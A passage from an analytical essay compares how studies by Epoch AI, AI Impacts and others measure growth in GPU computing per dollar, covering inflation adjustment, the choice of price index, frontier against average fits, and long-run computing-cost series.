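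For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses procurement cost, which it estimates from the cost of materials plus the manufacturing partner's margin. This leaves out the margin Google or Amazon earns by renting out the chips. At Google's cost, the TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but a buyer who paid 2.5 times that cost would see no advantage.

Procurement cost also leaves out changes in Google's margin on TPU rentals. If Google doubled its rents, customers would get half as much computing for their money, but measured progress for TPUs would stay the same, whereas measured progress for Nvidia's chips would slow if Nvidia doubled its prices. Procurement cost is therefore the right price for Google's own use of its chips, but it can give the wrong trend for customers.

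### Rising launch prices and missing prices

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices for Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose by 14.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, and by 22.7 percent a year for the top-performing GPU of each year. Over 18 years, the first rate multiplies prices by 12 and the second by 40. Prices in their data range from $1,300 to $55,000, not adjusted for inflation.

Epoch AI's prices imply similar growth for top-end GPUs. After inflation, the price rose 5.5-fold from the P100 to the GB300, or about 21 percent a year.

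Part of the rise in price per GPU comes from the B200 and B300, which each combine two large chips in one package that Del Sozzo and colleagues count as one GPU. Combining chips also raises performance, so it doesn't necessarily make computing more expensive. Performance per dollar still grew for the top GPUs, but by 2 to 3 percentage points a year less than for all GPUs, because their extra price growth outweighed their extra performance growth.

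The price trend for all GPUs describes individual chips poorly. It explains only 54 percent of the variation in launch prices on a logarithmic scale, compared with 97 percent for the top GPUs. At any date, data-center GPU prices vary widely, so the slope could depend on which GPUs have known prices.

Prices were missing more often for GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than for those with ordinary graphics memory (GDDR). HBM is faster and more expensive, and Nvidia has used it since 2016.

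| Memory | GPUs | GPUs with a price | Share with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR | 55 | 41 | 75% |
| HBM | 47 | 27 | 57% |
| All | 102 | 68 | 67% |

The published results can be used to check whether leaving out GPUs without prices distorts the performance trend. At 16 bits, the 68 GPUs with prices have slopes of 0.342 for performance per dollar and 0.138 for price. These add up to a performance slope of 0.480, or growth of 62 percent a year, which is almost exactly the rate for all 102 GPUs. Any distortion in the trend for performance per dollar must therefore come from the prices of the missing GPUs.

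Leaving out GPUs that lack a price probably makes progress look slightly too fast. GPUs with HBM tend to be expensive and all date from the second half of the period, so including more of them would probably raise average prices in that half. If a third of the GPUs since 2016 lack a price, and those cost about 70 percent more than the rest, including them would raise average prices after 2016 by about 20 percent. With evenly spaced launch dates, price growth would then rise from 14.8 to 16.6 percent a year, and growth in 16-bit performance per dollar would fall from 40.8 to 38.7 percent a year.

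The top-GPU series has a related problem, because Del Sozzo and colleagues chose each year's best GPU only from those with a published price. For 2023, they used the H100 NVL instead of a faster version of the H100 that had no published price. The H100 NVL's price-performance could be better or worse than the faster version's.

Bulk discounts could instead make growth faster. If large customers paid the full launch price in 2007 but got 20 percent off by 2025, 16-bit performance per dollar would have grown 42.6 percent a year instead of 40.8. There is some evidence for the slower-progress case, since GPUs with HBM lack prices more often, but the size of bulk discounts is a guess. Either example changes the growth rate by only about two percentage points.

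## Nominal dollars, real dollars and the choice of price index

Nominal prices are the amounts buyers paid at the time. Real prices are those amounts converted into the dollars of a single year, using a price index as the deflator. When the index rises over time, as consumer price indexes usually do, computing per dollar improves faster in real terms than in nominal terms.

### Why inflation shortens the doubling time

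Suppose a GPU sold for $5,000 in 2015 and delivered 10 TFLOP/s, and a GPU from 2025 sells for $20,000 and delivers 640 TFLOP/s. Nominal price-performance rose from 2 to 32 GFLOP/s per dollar. That is a 16-fold gain in ten years, or one doubling every 2.5 years.

If consumer prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, $5,000 in 2015 had the purchasing power of $6,400 in 2025. In 2025 dollars, the older GPU delivered 1.56 GFLOP/s per dollar. The gain is then 20.5-fold, and the doubling time falls to 2.3 years. Converting both prices into 2015 dollars gives the same result, because changing the base year multiplies every price by the same constant.

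If prices rise at a steady rate i, the adjustment adds ln(1 + i) to the slope of the log-linear fit. Dividing by ln 2 turns slopes into doublings per year:

1 / T(real) = 1 / T(nominal) + log₂(1 + i)

Inflation of 2 percent a year adds 0.029 doublings a year to real price-performance, or one extra doubling every 35 years. In growth rates, the same rule is 1 + g(real) = (1 + g(nominal)) × (1 + i), where i is the inflation rate. Inflation makes real growth higher than nominal growth, the opposite of its effect on wages, because price is in the denominator of price-performance.

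Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per nominal dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year, or 0.494 doublings a year (one every 2.03 years). Adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year adds 0.036 doublings, for a total of 0.529. Performance per real dollar therefore grew by 44.3 percent a year and doubled every 1.89 years.

Adjusting for inflation shortens the doubling time more when the trend is slow. A nominal doubling time of five years is 0.2 doublings a year. Adjusting for 2 percent inflation raises this to 0.229 and shortens the doubling time to 4.4 years. That is a reduction of more than seven months, compared with less than two months in the first case, even though this case assumes lower inflation.

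| Nominal doubling time (years) | Real, 1% inflation | Real, 2% inflation | Real, 3% inflation | Real, 4.5% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 2.66 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 4.67 | 4.38 | 4.12 | 3.80 |

The last column is close to recent US inflation. Consumer prices rose by 19.1 percent from 2019 to 2023, or about 4.5 percent a year, according to International Monetary Fund data in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (2024).

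When inflation varies, the exact adjustment depends on the chips' release dates. The real slope equals the nominal slope plus the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the price index at those dates. For a study with many chips from 2019 to 2023, the adjustment is therefore larger than one based on the long-run average inflation rate.

### A check with published figures

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is growth of 45 percent a year in nominal dollars and 49 percent in real dollars. Dividing 1.49 by 1.45 gives implied inflation of 2.8 percent a year. Because Epoch AI rounds both growth rates, the implied inflation could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.5 percent.

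The H100's real performance per dollar rose 25 percent over 2.75 years, which gives a separate estimate of the inflation adjustment. The cut in its assumed price accounts for a gain of 15 percent. The remaining factor of 1.08, or about 3 percent a year, must come from the consumer price index. The two estimates agree within rounding.

Adjusting for inflation shortens Epoch AI's doubling time from 1.87 to 1.74 years, a small change compared with the 90 percent interval for annual growth, which runs from 36 to 66 percent. But the adjustment matters more in the early part of the series, from 2023 to mid-2024, when real price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year. Inflation of 2.8 percent accounts for about half of that growth, and nominal growth was about 3 percent a year.

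The US government published no consumer price index for October 2025 because of a shutdown, so Epoch AI used the average of November and December for the last quarter. At 3 percent inflation, this makes the last point about 0.1 percent too high relative to the others.

### Who uses which dollars

AI Impacts adjusted both its release prices and its street prices with the consumer price index and stated them in 2019 dollars. Our World in Data uses the same index but 2024 dollars. In a note about AI spending, it explains that no comprehensive index of AI-specific prices exists, so it chose one that captures opportunity cost, meaning the other things the money could have bought. The same reasoning applies to buying GPUs.

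For its 2024 estimate for leading data-center hardware, Epoch AI divided each nominal price by a "data industry producer price index" for the GPU's release date, then multiplied the result by the index for October 2022, when the H100 came out. It took the index from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis but did not name the exact series.

Two indexes on the bank's website fit the description. One covers data processing and related services. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2024), it rose from 100 in December 2003 to 113.0 in October 2022 and 115.7 in November 2024, an average of 0.7 percent a year. The other also includes hosting. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026), it rose from 100 in December 2000 to 122.7 in April 2026, an average of 0.8 percent a year. Because the two rates are so close, it probably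 makes little difference which index Epoch AI used.

Both indexes track what companies charge for data services rather than what chips cost, and both have risen much more slowly than consumer prices. From 2019 to 2023, the first rose by 6.6 percent, about a third of the rise in consumer prices. A GPU price of $10,000 in 2019 converts to $10,660 in 2023 dollars using this index, but $11,910 using consumer prices. Epoch AI's estimate is in real dollars, but the adjustment is so small that the estimate is close to a nominal one.

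Del Sozzo and colleagues kept prices nominal to make their figures comparable with official price studies. They say readers can easily adjust the figures with a deflator of their choice.

Epoch AI's 2022 study does not mention inflation or a price index. It probably used nominal prices, but it took them from two existing datasets whose compilers might already have adjusted them for inflation. Epoch AI couldn't publish the merged data, so outsiders can't check whether they did. Assuming 2 percent annual inflation, the published doubling time of 2.46 years would become 2.30 years in real dollars if it is nominal, or 2.65 years in nominal dollars if it is already real. Both converted figures lie within the study's 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

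The next table gives the main results in both nominal and real dollars. Except for Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the conversions assume consumer inflation of 2 percent a year for series that end by 2021 and 2.5 percent for the others. For Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, they also assume that its industry index rose by 1 percent a year, roughly the rate of the data processing index since 2016.

| Study | Published in | Nominal doubling time (years) | Real doubling time, consumer prices (years) |
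|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit, street prices | Real dollars | 5.99 | 5.12 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit, street prices | Real dollars | 3.29 | 3.01 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-add, street prices | Real dollars | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Epoch AI 2022, if nominal | Not stated | 2.46 | 2.30 |
| Epoch AI 2022, if real | Not stated | 2.65 | 2.46 |
| Epoch AI 2024 | Real dollars, industry index | 2.75 | 2.50 |
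| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nominal dollars | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nominal dollars | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| Epoch AI 2026 | Both | 1.87 | 1.74 |

The nominal figures for AI Impacts are also approximate because it adjusted prices for inflation before picking the cheapest GPU in each period. It might sometimes have picked a different GPU using nominal prices.

### Matching the index to the question

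Nominal price-performance is the right measure for a budget in nominal dollars, such as a company's spending plan for the next five years. Adjusting for consumer prices suits a comparison between computing and everything else people could buy. An index of data-service prices is useful to a data-center owner who wants to know whether chips are getting cheaper relative to the services the data center sells.

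Forecasters should measure spending and price-performance in the same kind of dollars, either nominal or real. Suppose AI spending grows by 50 percent a year in nominal dollars. With Epoch AI's nominal price-performance growth of 45 percent a year, the amount of computing purchased grows by a factor of 1.50 × 1.45 = 2.18 each year. Using the real rate of 49 percent instead gives a factor of 2.24, which counts inflation twice. After ten years, the forecast would be about 30 percent too high.

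### Why a computer price index hides progress

Statisticians usually adjust indexes of computer prices for quality, which complicates using one for computer chips. Madison365, a news site, gives the example of a $1,500 computer that is more powerful than the previous year's $1,500 model. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the improvement as a fall in price.

Deflating GPU prices with such an index removes progress that GPUs share with other computers. If the index fell by 10 percent a year, for example, the 40.8 percent annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found would drop to 27 percent (1.408 × 0.90 = 1.27), and the doubling time would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 years. In the extreme case, an index of the price per FLOP/s of the same GPUs would cancel all the measured growth, because it would fall as fast as price-performance rose.

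Prices for Intel's processors show how large the effect could be. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites research by Byrne and co-authors that found these prices fell 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Deflating by this rate would turn the 40.8 percent growth into a decline of 18 percent a year. GPUs would still have been getting better value, but more slowly than Intel's processors had.

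*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* lists a 29 percent yearly rise in the processors' performance as a separate gain, but the 42 percent fall almost certainly includes better performance, so adding the 29 percent would count the same progress twice. If ordinary selling prices had fallen 42 percent a year for nine years, a $300 processor would cost about $2 at the end.

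Official indexes for broader groups of products have moved much less. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026), the price index for information processing equipment fell from 100 in 2017 to 92.4 in 2021, then rose to 99.3 in 2025. Using it as the deflator would lower measured growth in price-performance by about 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2021 and raise it by almost as much from 2021 to 2025. Over the whole period, the result would be almost the same as in nominal dollars.

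Computer and chip prices then rose sharply in 2026. The Richmond Fed reports that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components were 26.0 percent higher in April than a year earlier, the largest rise in data going back to 1984. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, the index had changed slowly for years before rising about 19 percent between January and May.

Deflating GPU prices with a chip-price index would hide such an increase. If GPUs also became 19 percent more expensive, buyers would get 16 percent less computing for each nominal dollar, but the deflated series would stay flat. If GPU prices didn't change, the deflated series would show a 19 percent improvement in four months without any new or cheaper GPU.

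### How much disagreement inflation can explain

The shortest and longest published doubling times for 32-bit price-performance, 1.5 and 5.1 years, correspond to 0.67 and 0.20 doublings a year. Inflation of 2 to 3 percent a year accounts for 0.03 to 0.04 doublings a year, less than a tenth of the difference. Inflation would have to be about 39 percent a year to turn a nominal doubling time of 5.1 years into a real one of 1.5.

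Converting estimates to real dollars can increase the disagreement between them. AI Impacts' doubling time of 5.1 years is already in real dollars, but the 2.55 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 32 bits is in nominal dollars and shortens to 2.33 years when converted. Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rate at 32 bits and Epoch AI's rate for leading data-center hardware are close in nominal dollars, at 31 and 30 percent a year. Adjusting both for consumer prices raises them to about 35 and 32 percent.

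Inflation matters more when comparing the current estimates because they are closer together. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of a 1.7-year doubling time is in real dollars. Converting Del Sozzo and colleagues' 32-bit result to real dollars removes about a fifth of the gap between the two, measured in doublings per year. At 16 bits, the conversion removes nearly half of the gap, leaving real growth of 44 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's 49 percent.

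## All chips or only the best

A study can fit its trend line to every chip on its list or only to the best ones, known as the frontier. Published studies define "best" differently, so they select different chips.

### Three rules

AI Impacts tracks the lowest price per FLOP/s. For release prices, every ten days it records the lowest price per FLOP/s among all GPUs released so far. A GPU therefore stays in the series until a better one comes out, and the series never gets worse. For street prices, it drops the cheapest 5 percent in each ten-day period and takes the lowest price that remains, so this series can get worse, as it did in 2017.

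For its 2022 study, Epoch AI selected the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month. This seems to mean the best GPU released that month, even if an older one was better value. The rule selected 57 GPUs over 16 years, so most months have no GPU in the sample.

Del Sozzo and colleagues take the fastest Nvidia data-center GPU of each year, whatever it costs. They average each GPU's peak speeds at 16, 32 and 64 bits, using tensor cores where available, and skip GPUs without a published release price. That leaves 18 GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The average mostly reflects 16-bit speed, which on the B200, for example, makes up two thirds of the sum of the three.

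The next table applies the three rules to ten invented chips. For simplicity, each chip has only one peak speed.

| Chip | Release | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Price (dollars) | GFLOP/s per dollar | Best value so far | Best value of the month | Fastest of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | March 2016 | 5 | 250 | 20 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Q | March 2016 | 10 | 2,500 | 4 | – | – | Yes |
| R | September 2016 | 6 | 400 | 15 | – | Yes | – |
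| S | March 2018 | 12 | 400 | 30 | Yes | Yes | – |
| T | March 2018 | 30 | 6,000 | 5 | – | – | Yes |
| U | September 2020 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 | Yes | Yes | – |
| V | September 2020 | 100 | 12,500 | 8 | – | – | Yes |
| W | March 2022 | 18 | 500 | 36 | – | Yes | – |
| X | September 2022 | 80 | 1,000 | 80 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Y | September 2022 | 360 | 40,000 | 9 | – | – | Yes |

Chip W is the best of its month only because no other chip came out that month. Chip U had offered better value 18 months earlier. The fastest chips (Q, T, V and Y) don't qualify under either of the other rules.

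| Chips in the fit | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| All ten | 4.2 |
| Best value so far, each chip counted once | 3.5 |
| Best value so far, repeated every ten days until the end of 2022 | 4.4 |
| Best value of the month | 3.8 |
| Fastest of the year | 5.2 |

Entering the record-holding chip as a new data point every ten days adds almost a year to the doubling time. Chip U held the record for two years, so it appears 73 times, while chip X appears only about a dozen times.

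*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, uses another rule, the Pareto frontier. Applied to chips, this rule keeps a chip unless another on sale is both faster and cheaper. All ten invented chips would qualify at release, so the rule can be a weak filter. The study also includes performance in its regression to separate the fall in price over time from the higher price of better models.

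### What the studies found

Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (33 percent growth a year) across all 470 GPUs, and every 2.95 years (26 percent a year) for the best GPU of each month. The 95 percent interval for the best GPUs was 2.54 to 3.52 years. Over 15 years, the slower growth halved the ratio of the best GPUs' price-performance to the average.

This gap seems to exist because the top GPUs' raw performance grew more slowly, not because their prices rose faster. Raw performance doubled every 2.69 years for the top GPUs and every 2.31 years for all GPUs. If both top-GPU figures cover the same 57 models, prices rose by about 2 percent a year in both groups. Epoch AI doesn't explain why the top GPUs improved more slowly.

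Epoch AI examined top GPUs because developers tend to train the latest AI models on state-of-the-art hardware. But it chose the GPUs with the best price-performance, and in a given month the best may be a cheap gaming card. Choosing the fastest GPUs would fit that reason better.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that performance per dollar improved more slowly for top GPUs, but in their data this was because those GPUs' launch prices rose faster.

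| Yearly growth | Fastest GPU of each year | All data-center GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 69% | 62% |
| 32-bit performance | 58% | 51% |
| Release price | 23% | 15% |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 38% | 41% |
| 32-bit performance per dollar | 29% | 31% |

Across computing and memory measures, yearly gains per dollar were 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points lower for the top GPUs than for all GPUs. For 16-bit performance, this lengthens the doubling time from 2.0 to 2.2 years, a difference within the margin of error for a trend line fitted to 18 chips.

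These top GPUs are faster, but they provide hardly any more computing per dollar. At 16 bits, they average 11.6 GFLOP/s per dollar, compared with 11.4 for all 68 GPUs with a known price.

Part of the disagreement between Epoch AI and AI Impacts could come from comparing all chips with only the best. Using release prices, AI Impacts found that price-performance grew by 0.080 orders of magnitude a year for its best-value GPUs. Epoch AI found 0.122 for all GPUs and 0.102 for the best of each month, so comparing best with best removes about half of the gap.

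### Why the best and the average grow at different rates

The slopes add up as they do in the composition effect:

frontier slope = average slope + yearly growth of the best chips' lead over the average

The best chips' lead can grow because they improve faster than the others, or shrink because the others catch up. It can also change temporarily as buyers move to a new generation. The next table shows this for Nvidia's chips, using Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The average is weighted by spending.

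| Quarter | Best Nvidia chip | Average Nvidia purchase | Lead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07-fold |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.67-fold |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 2.33 | 2.13 | 1.09-fold |

Both series rose nearly threefold, but a line fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 61 percent a year for the best chip and 48 percent for the average. The best chip's figure jumped as soon as the GB200 went on sale, near the middle of the period, where a jump raises the slope of the line most. The average rose later, as buyers switched to the new chip.

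With Google's and Amazon's chips included, the price-performance of the average purchase improved by 80 percent from late 2024 to late 2025. The best chip listed, the TPU v6e, improved by 3 percent, all of it from the inflation adjustment, so its lead over the average shrank from 4.4-fold to 2.5-fold. A frontier fit for that year would have shown almost no progress, although buyers were getting much more for their money.

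### More chips, better best

The best of many chips tends to be better than the best of a few, even if the typical chip is the same. Suppose price-performance varies randomly around the average in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best chip's expected lead over the average then depends only on how many chips were released.

| Chips released in the period | Expected lead of the best (doublings) | Lead as a multiple of the typical chip |
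|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.8 |

If the typical chip doubles in price-performance every 2.5 years, it doubles four times in ten years. If the number of new chips also grows steadily from 5 to 50 a year over that period, the best chip's lead over the typical chip grows by 1.1 doublings. The best chip's doubling time is then 2.0 years instead of 2.5, although the underlying technology has improved no faster.

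A rise in the number of listed chips affects the calculation the same way whether makers released more chips or researchers found more of them. The frontier therefore looks too steep if the dataset covers recent years better than earlier ones, and too flat if it covers them worse. This might have affected Epoch AI's monthly series, because in a month with only one GPU listed, that GPU counts as the best.

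### Thin early data

Leaving chips out of a dataset can raise or lower the average price-performance, but it can only lower the frontier. If the best chip of the first year is missing, the frontier starts too low and appears to rise faster than it did.

For example, suppose frontier price-performance doubles every four years, and a study fits a trend to eleven yearly points spanning ten years. If the first point is half its true value, the fitted doubling time falls to 3.4 years. With six yearly points spanning five years, the same error cuts it to 2.5 years.

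AI Impacts suspected this problem in its release prices. The lowest price per FLOP/s fell steeply before late 2007, which it attributed to a lack of data. It also suspected that its first GPU from 2007 wasn't the cheapest available, so it left that point out of the fit and found that the lowest price fell tenfold every 12.5 years.

AI Impacts tested the 2017 record, at the other end of the series, by offering a $20 bounty for a cheaper GPU. It had no comparable test for the early years. If later data points from those years also left out the cheapest GPUs, true progress was even slower than the published figure.

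### A few chips and a few dates

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 1.74 million electronic components. They tracked technical specifications, such as memory clock speed, rather than price-performance. For specifications where higher is better, they calculated the 99th percentile of each year's products, then took the highest such value up to that year. They used only years with at least 40 products.

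In an analysis of 29 specifications, typically only about 1.5 percent of products came within 25 percent of the frontier. Progress also came in jumps. When the frontier rose by more than about 26 percent in one year, that year accounted for an average of 79 percent of the gain over three years.

Computing per dollar also seems to advance unevenly. In AI Impacts' release-price data, the best value did not improve from early 2009 to 2011, or from 2017 until the data ended in early 2020. A growth rate based on only the best chips can therefore depend on a few chips and their release dates.

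The 99th percentile is less sensitive to sample size than the single best product, but GPU studies rarely have enough chips to use it. Epoch AI's 470 GPUs average about 29 a year, fewer than the minimum of 40, so the 99th percentile is practically the same as the best GPU.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression is a compromise between fitting a line to all the chips and fitting one only to the best. It uses every chip but places the line so that a chosen share of them lies below it. At the 90th percentile, about 90% of the chips are below the line.

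Instead of squared distances, quantile regression adds up the pinball loss. For a chosen share q and a chip at distance u from the line on the logarithmic scale,

- loss = q × u if the chip is above the line
- loss = (1 − q) × u if the chip is below the line

At q = 0.9, a chip above the line adds nine times as much to the fitting error as one equally far below it, so the line moves up until only about a tenth of the chips remain above it.

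An erroneously low price has little effect on such a line. If a chip is already above the line, an error that makes it look ten times better doesn't move the line. In a series of the best value so far, the same error would create a false record that lasted until a chip with an accurate price beat it. The 5 percent cut similarly protects AI Impacts' street-price series.

Fitting trend lines at several percentiles can also show whether the best chips are improving faster than the typical one. If they are, the 95th-percentile line for price-performance will be steeper than the 50th. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) fits lines at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles to computers' core counts, clock speeds and cache sizes, because these had varied widely since about 2000.

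Researchers can also check the method against later data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit the 98th percentile of language models' benchmark scores against training compute. They chose a high percentile instead of the maximum because outliers were common. They then tested each curve on models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. A GPU study could do the same by fitting a line to chips released before 2020 and counting how many later chips lie above its extension.

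The main obstacle is again the number of chips. At the 90th percentile, 47 of Epoch AI's 470 GPUs would be above the line, or about three a year, but only about seven of the 68 that Del Sozzo and colleagues could price. At the 98th percentile, only one or two of those 68 would be above it. The 75th or 80th percentile is a more realistic choice for a list that short.

### Choosing a fit

For a buyer who can choose any chip, the best price-performance on the market at each date is a better guide than the best new release of each month, because older chips still on sale are also options. The comparison should include only chips that the buyer can get in sufficient numbers and use for the job. For example, the TPU v6e leads Epoch AI's figures, but at Google's own procurement cost, which outside customers probably can't get.

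A buyer tied to one vendor needs the same kind of frontier, but only for that vendor's chips. For Nvidia from 2023 to 2025, the fitted rate of 61 percent a year mostly reflects when Blackwell arrived. The total gain of 2.9-fold in 2.75 years, or 48 percent a year, is a safer summary for such a short period. A buyer who always needs the fastest Nvidia GPU should instead use the per-dollar rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for top GPUs.

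The raw performance of each year's fastest chip is a good measure of technical progress, in the sense of how much computing engineers can put into one device. Performance per dollar is less suitable for this purpose because it also depends on what the maker charges. A study of how cheaply the industry can supply computing should use quantile regression on a broad list of chips, or fit a line through all the chips if the list is short.

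## Time period, breaks and long-run computing series

A log-linear fit averages fast and slow years into one rate, so the doubling time depends on where the data start and end. GPU series cover less than 20 years. For a longer view, researchers often cite William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which traces the cost of computing from clerks with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Epoch AI lists its result as a doubling time of 1.6 years.

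### How Nordhaus measured computing

Nordhaus measures computer power relative to a person calculating by hand. One unit is the power of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula that also covers memory, word length, and input and output speed. After that he used benchmark programs, including chess, word processing and crash simulations. A colleague checked the joins by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by that test, and 410 billion times as fast by the joined index.

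Nordhaus divided the cost of using a machine, rather than its purchase price, by its performance. He charged 10 percent of the price per year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs, which were a substantial part of the total for many computers. For calculation by hand, the cost is the clerk's wage. A million units of computing took 278 hours by hand and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. His main deflator is the price index for gross domestic product (GDP), which covers everything the economy produces.

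| Period | Yearly fall in cost, logarithmic rate | Yearly rise in computing per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 |

The second column is the slope of the log-linear fit multiplied by 100, the scale Nordhaus uses for nearly all his growth rates. His average since 1945 is 45 percent a year on this scale, which equals ordinary growth of 57 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years.

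Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.6 years comes from an earlier draft, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), which gave average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. This must be ordinary growth, because the draft's decade-by-decade rates average only 42 percent on the logarithmic scale, or 52 percent in ordinary terms. The 2007 version gives 45 percent on the logarithmic scale, so its doubling time is slightly shorter even though the growth rate looks lower.

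### Why 1.6 years is not a GPU figure

Nordhaus priced whole computers. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The rest of the price covered things such as the hard drive, ports, software and assembly. Nordhaus estimated that if computing's share of a computer's price fell from 100 percent in 1965 to 25 percent in 2005, the cost of the computing part alone would have fallen by 48 percent a year, rather than 45 percent. That would shorten the doubling time by about a month.

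The choice of benchmark made a bigger difference. From 1992 to 2002, performance per real dollar doubled every 1.1 years by Nordhaus's index but every 1.3 years by WorldBench, a test of office and home software. Neither index measures the peak speed of matrix arithmetic, which most GPU studies use.

The most important difference between Nordhaus's series and Epoch AI's GPU data is the years they cover. Nordhaus's data end in 2006, when Epoch AI's begin, so the two hardly overlap. His average includes two decades in which computing per dollar doubled about once a year, and one, 1975 to 1985, in which it grew more slowly than in most current GPU estimates. A GPU doubling time of 2.5 years is longer than his average but well within the range of his individual decades.

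### Other long series

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated long-run trends in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), they found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), but every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended another dataset to 2014 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

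| Series | Years | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus 2001 | 1940–2001 | Mostly MIPS and benchmarks | 1.6 |
| Nordhaus 2007 | 1945–2006 | Formulas and benchmarks | 1.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | 1940s–2000s | MIPS | 1.7 (95% interval 1.6–1.8) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | 1940s–2000s | FLOP/s | 2.3 (95% interval 2.0–2.8) |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber 2014 | 1940–2014 | MIPS | 1.6 |
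| Muehlhauser and Rieber 2014 | 2000–2014 | MIPS | 1.2 |

The MIPS figures from Nordhaus and from Muehlhauser and Rieber both build on data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different collection, which makes their doubling time of 1.7 years the better check on the other figures.

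Sandberg and Bostrom's doubling time of 2.3 years for FLOP/s is the most comparable of these to a GPU figure, because it counts the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI compares its GPU trend with a historical doubling time of 2.32 years for ordinary processors, which it credits to AI Impacts. AI Impacts took its long-run estimate of 7.7 years per tenfold gain, equivalent to doubling every 2.32 years, from Sandberg and Bostrom, so Epoch AI almost certainly lists one result under two names.

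A constant rate also describes these long histories poorly. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long series on information technology, including computing speed, and rejected steady exponential growth in all six. They used Koh and Magee's dataset, which Muehlhauser and Rieber extended.

### Did progress slow down?

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, a doubling time of 1.2 years. For the best-value GPUs, the recent rate was tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of 3.0 to 4.8 years. AI Impacts read that range off a chart of 32-bit peak performance at release prices.

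AI Impacts also used old copies of a web page where the benchmarking site Passmark listed the best-value GPUs. It tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 to avoid the errors and oddities at the very top. Price-performance in that series doubled every 3.7 years.

No single series shows the slowdown. The four-year figure comes mainly from processors and whole computers measured in MIPS, and the recent one from GPUs measured in FLOP/s. AI Impacts acknowledged that the different measures might explain the gap, and it saw no slowing within its GPU data between 2011 and 2017. Only two of the four datasets behind the four-year figure go past 2002. One appears to decline sharply in its last few years, and the other is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious.

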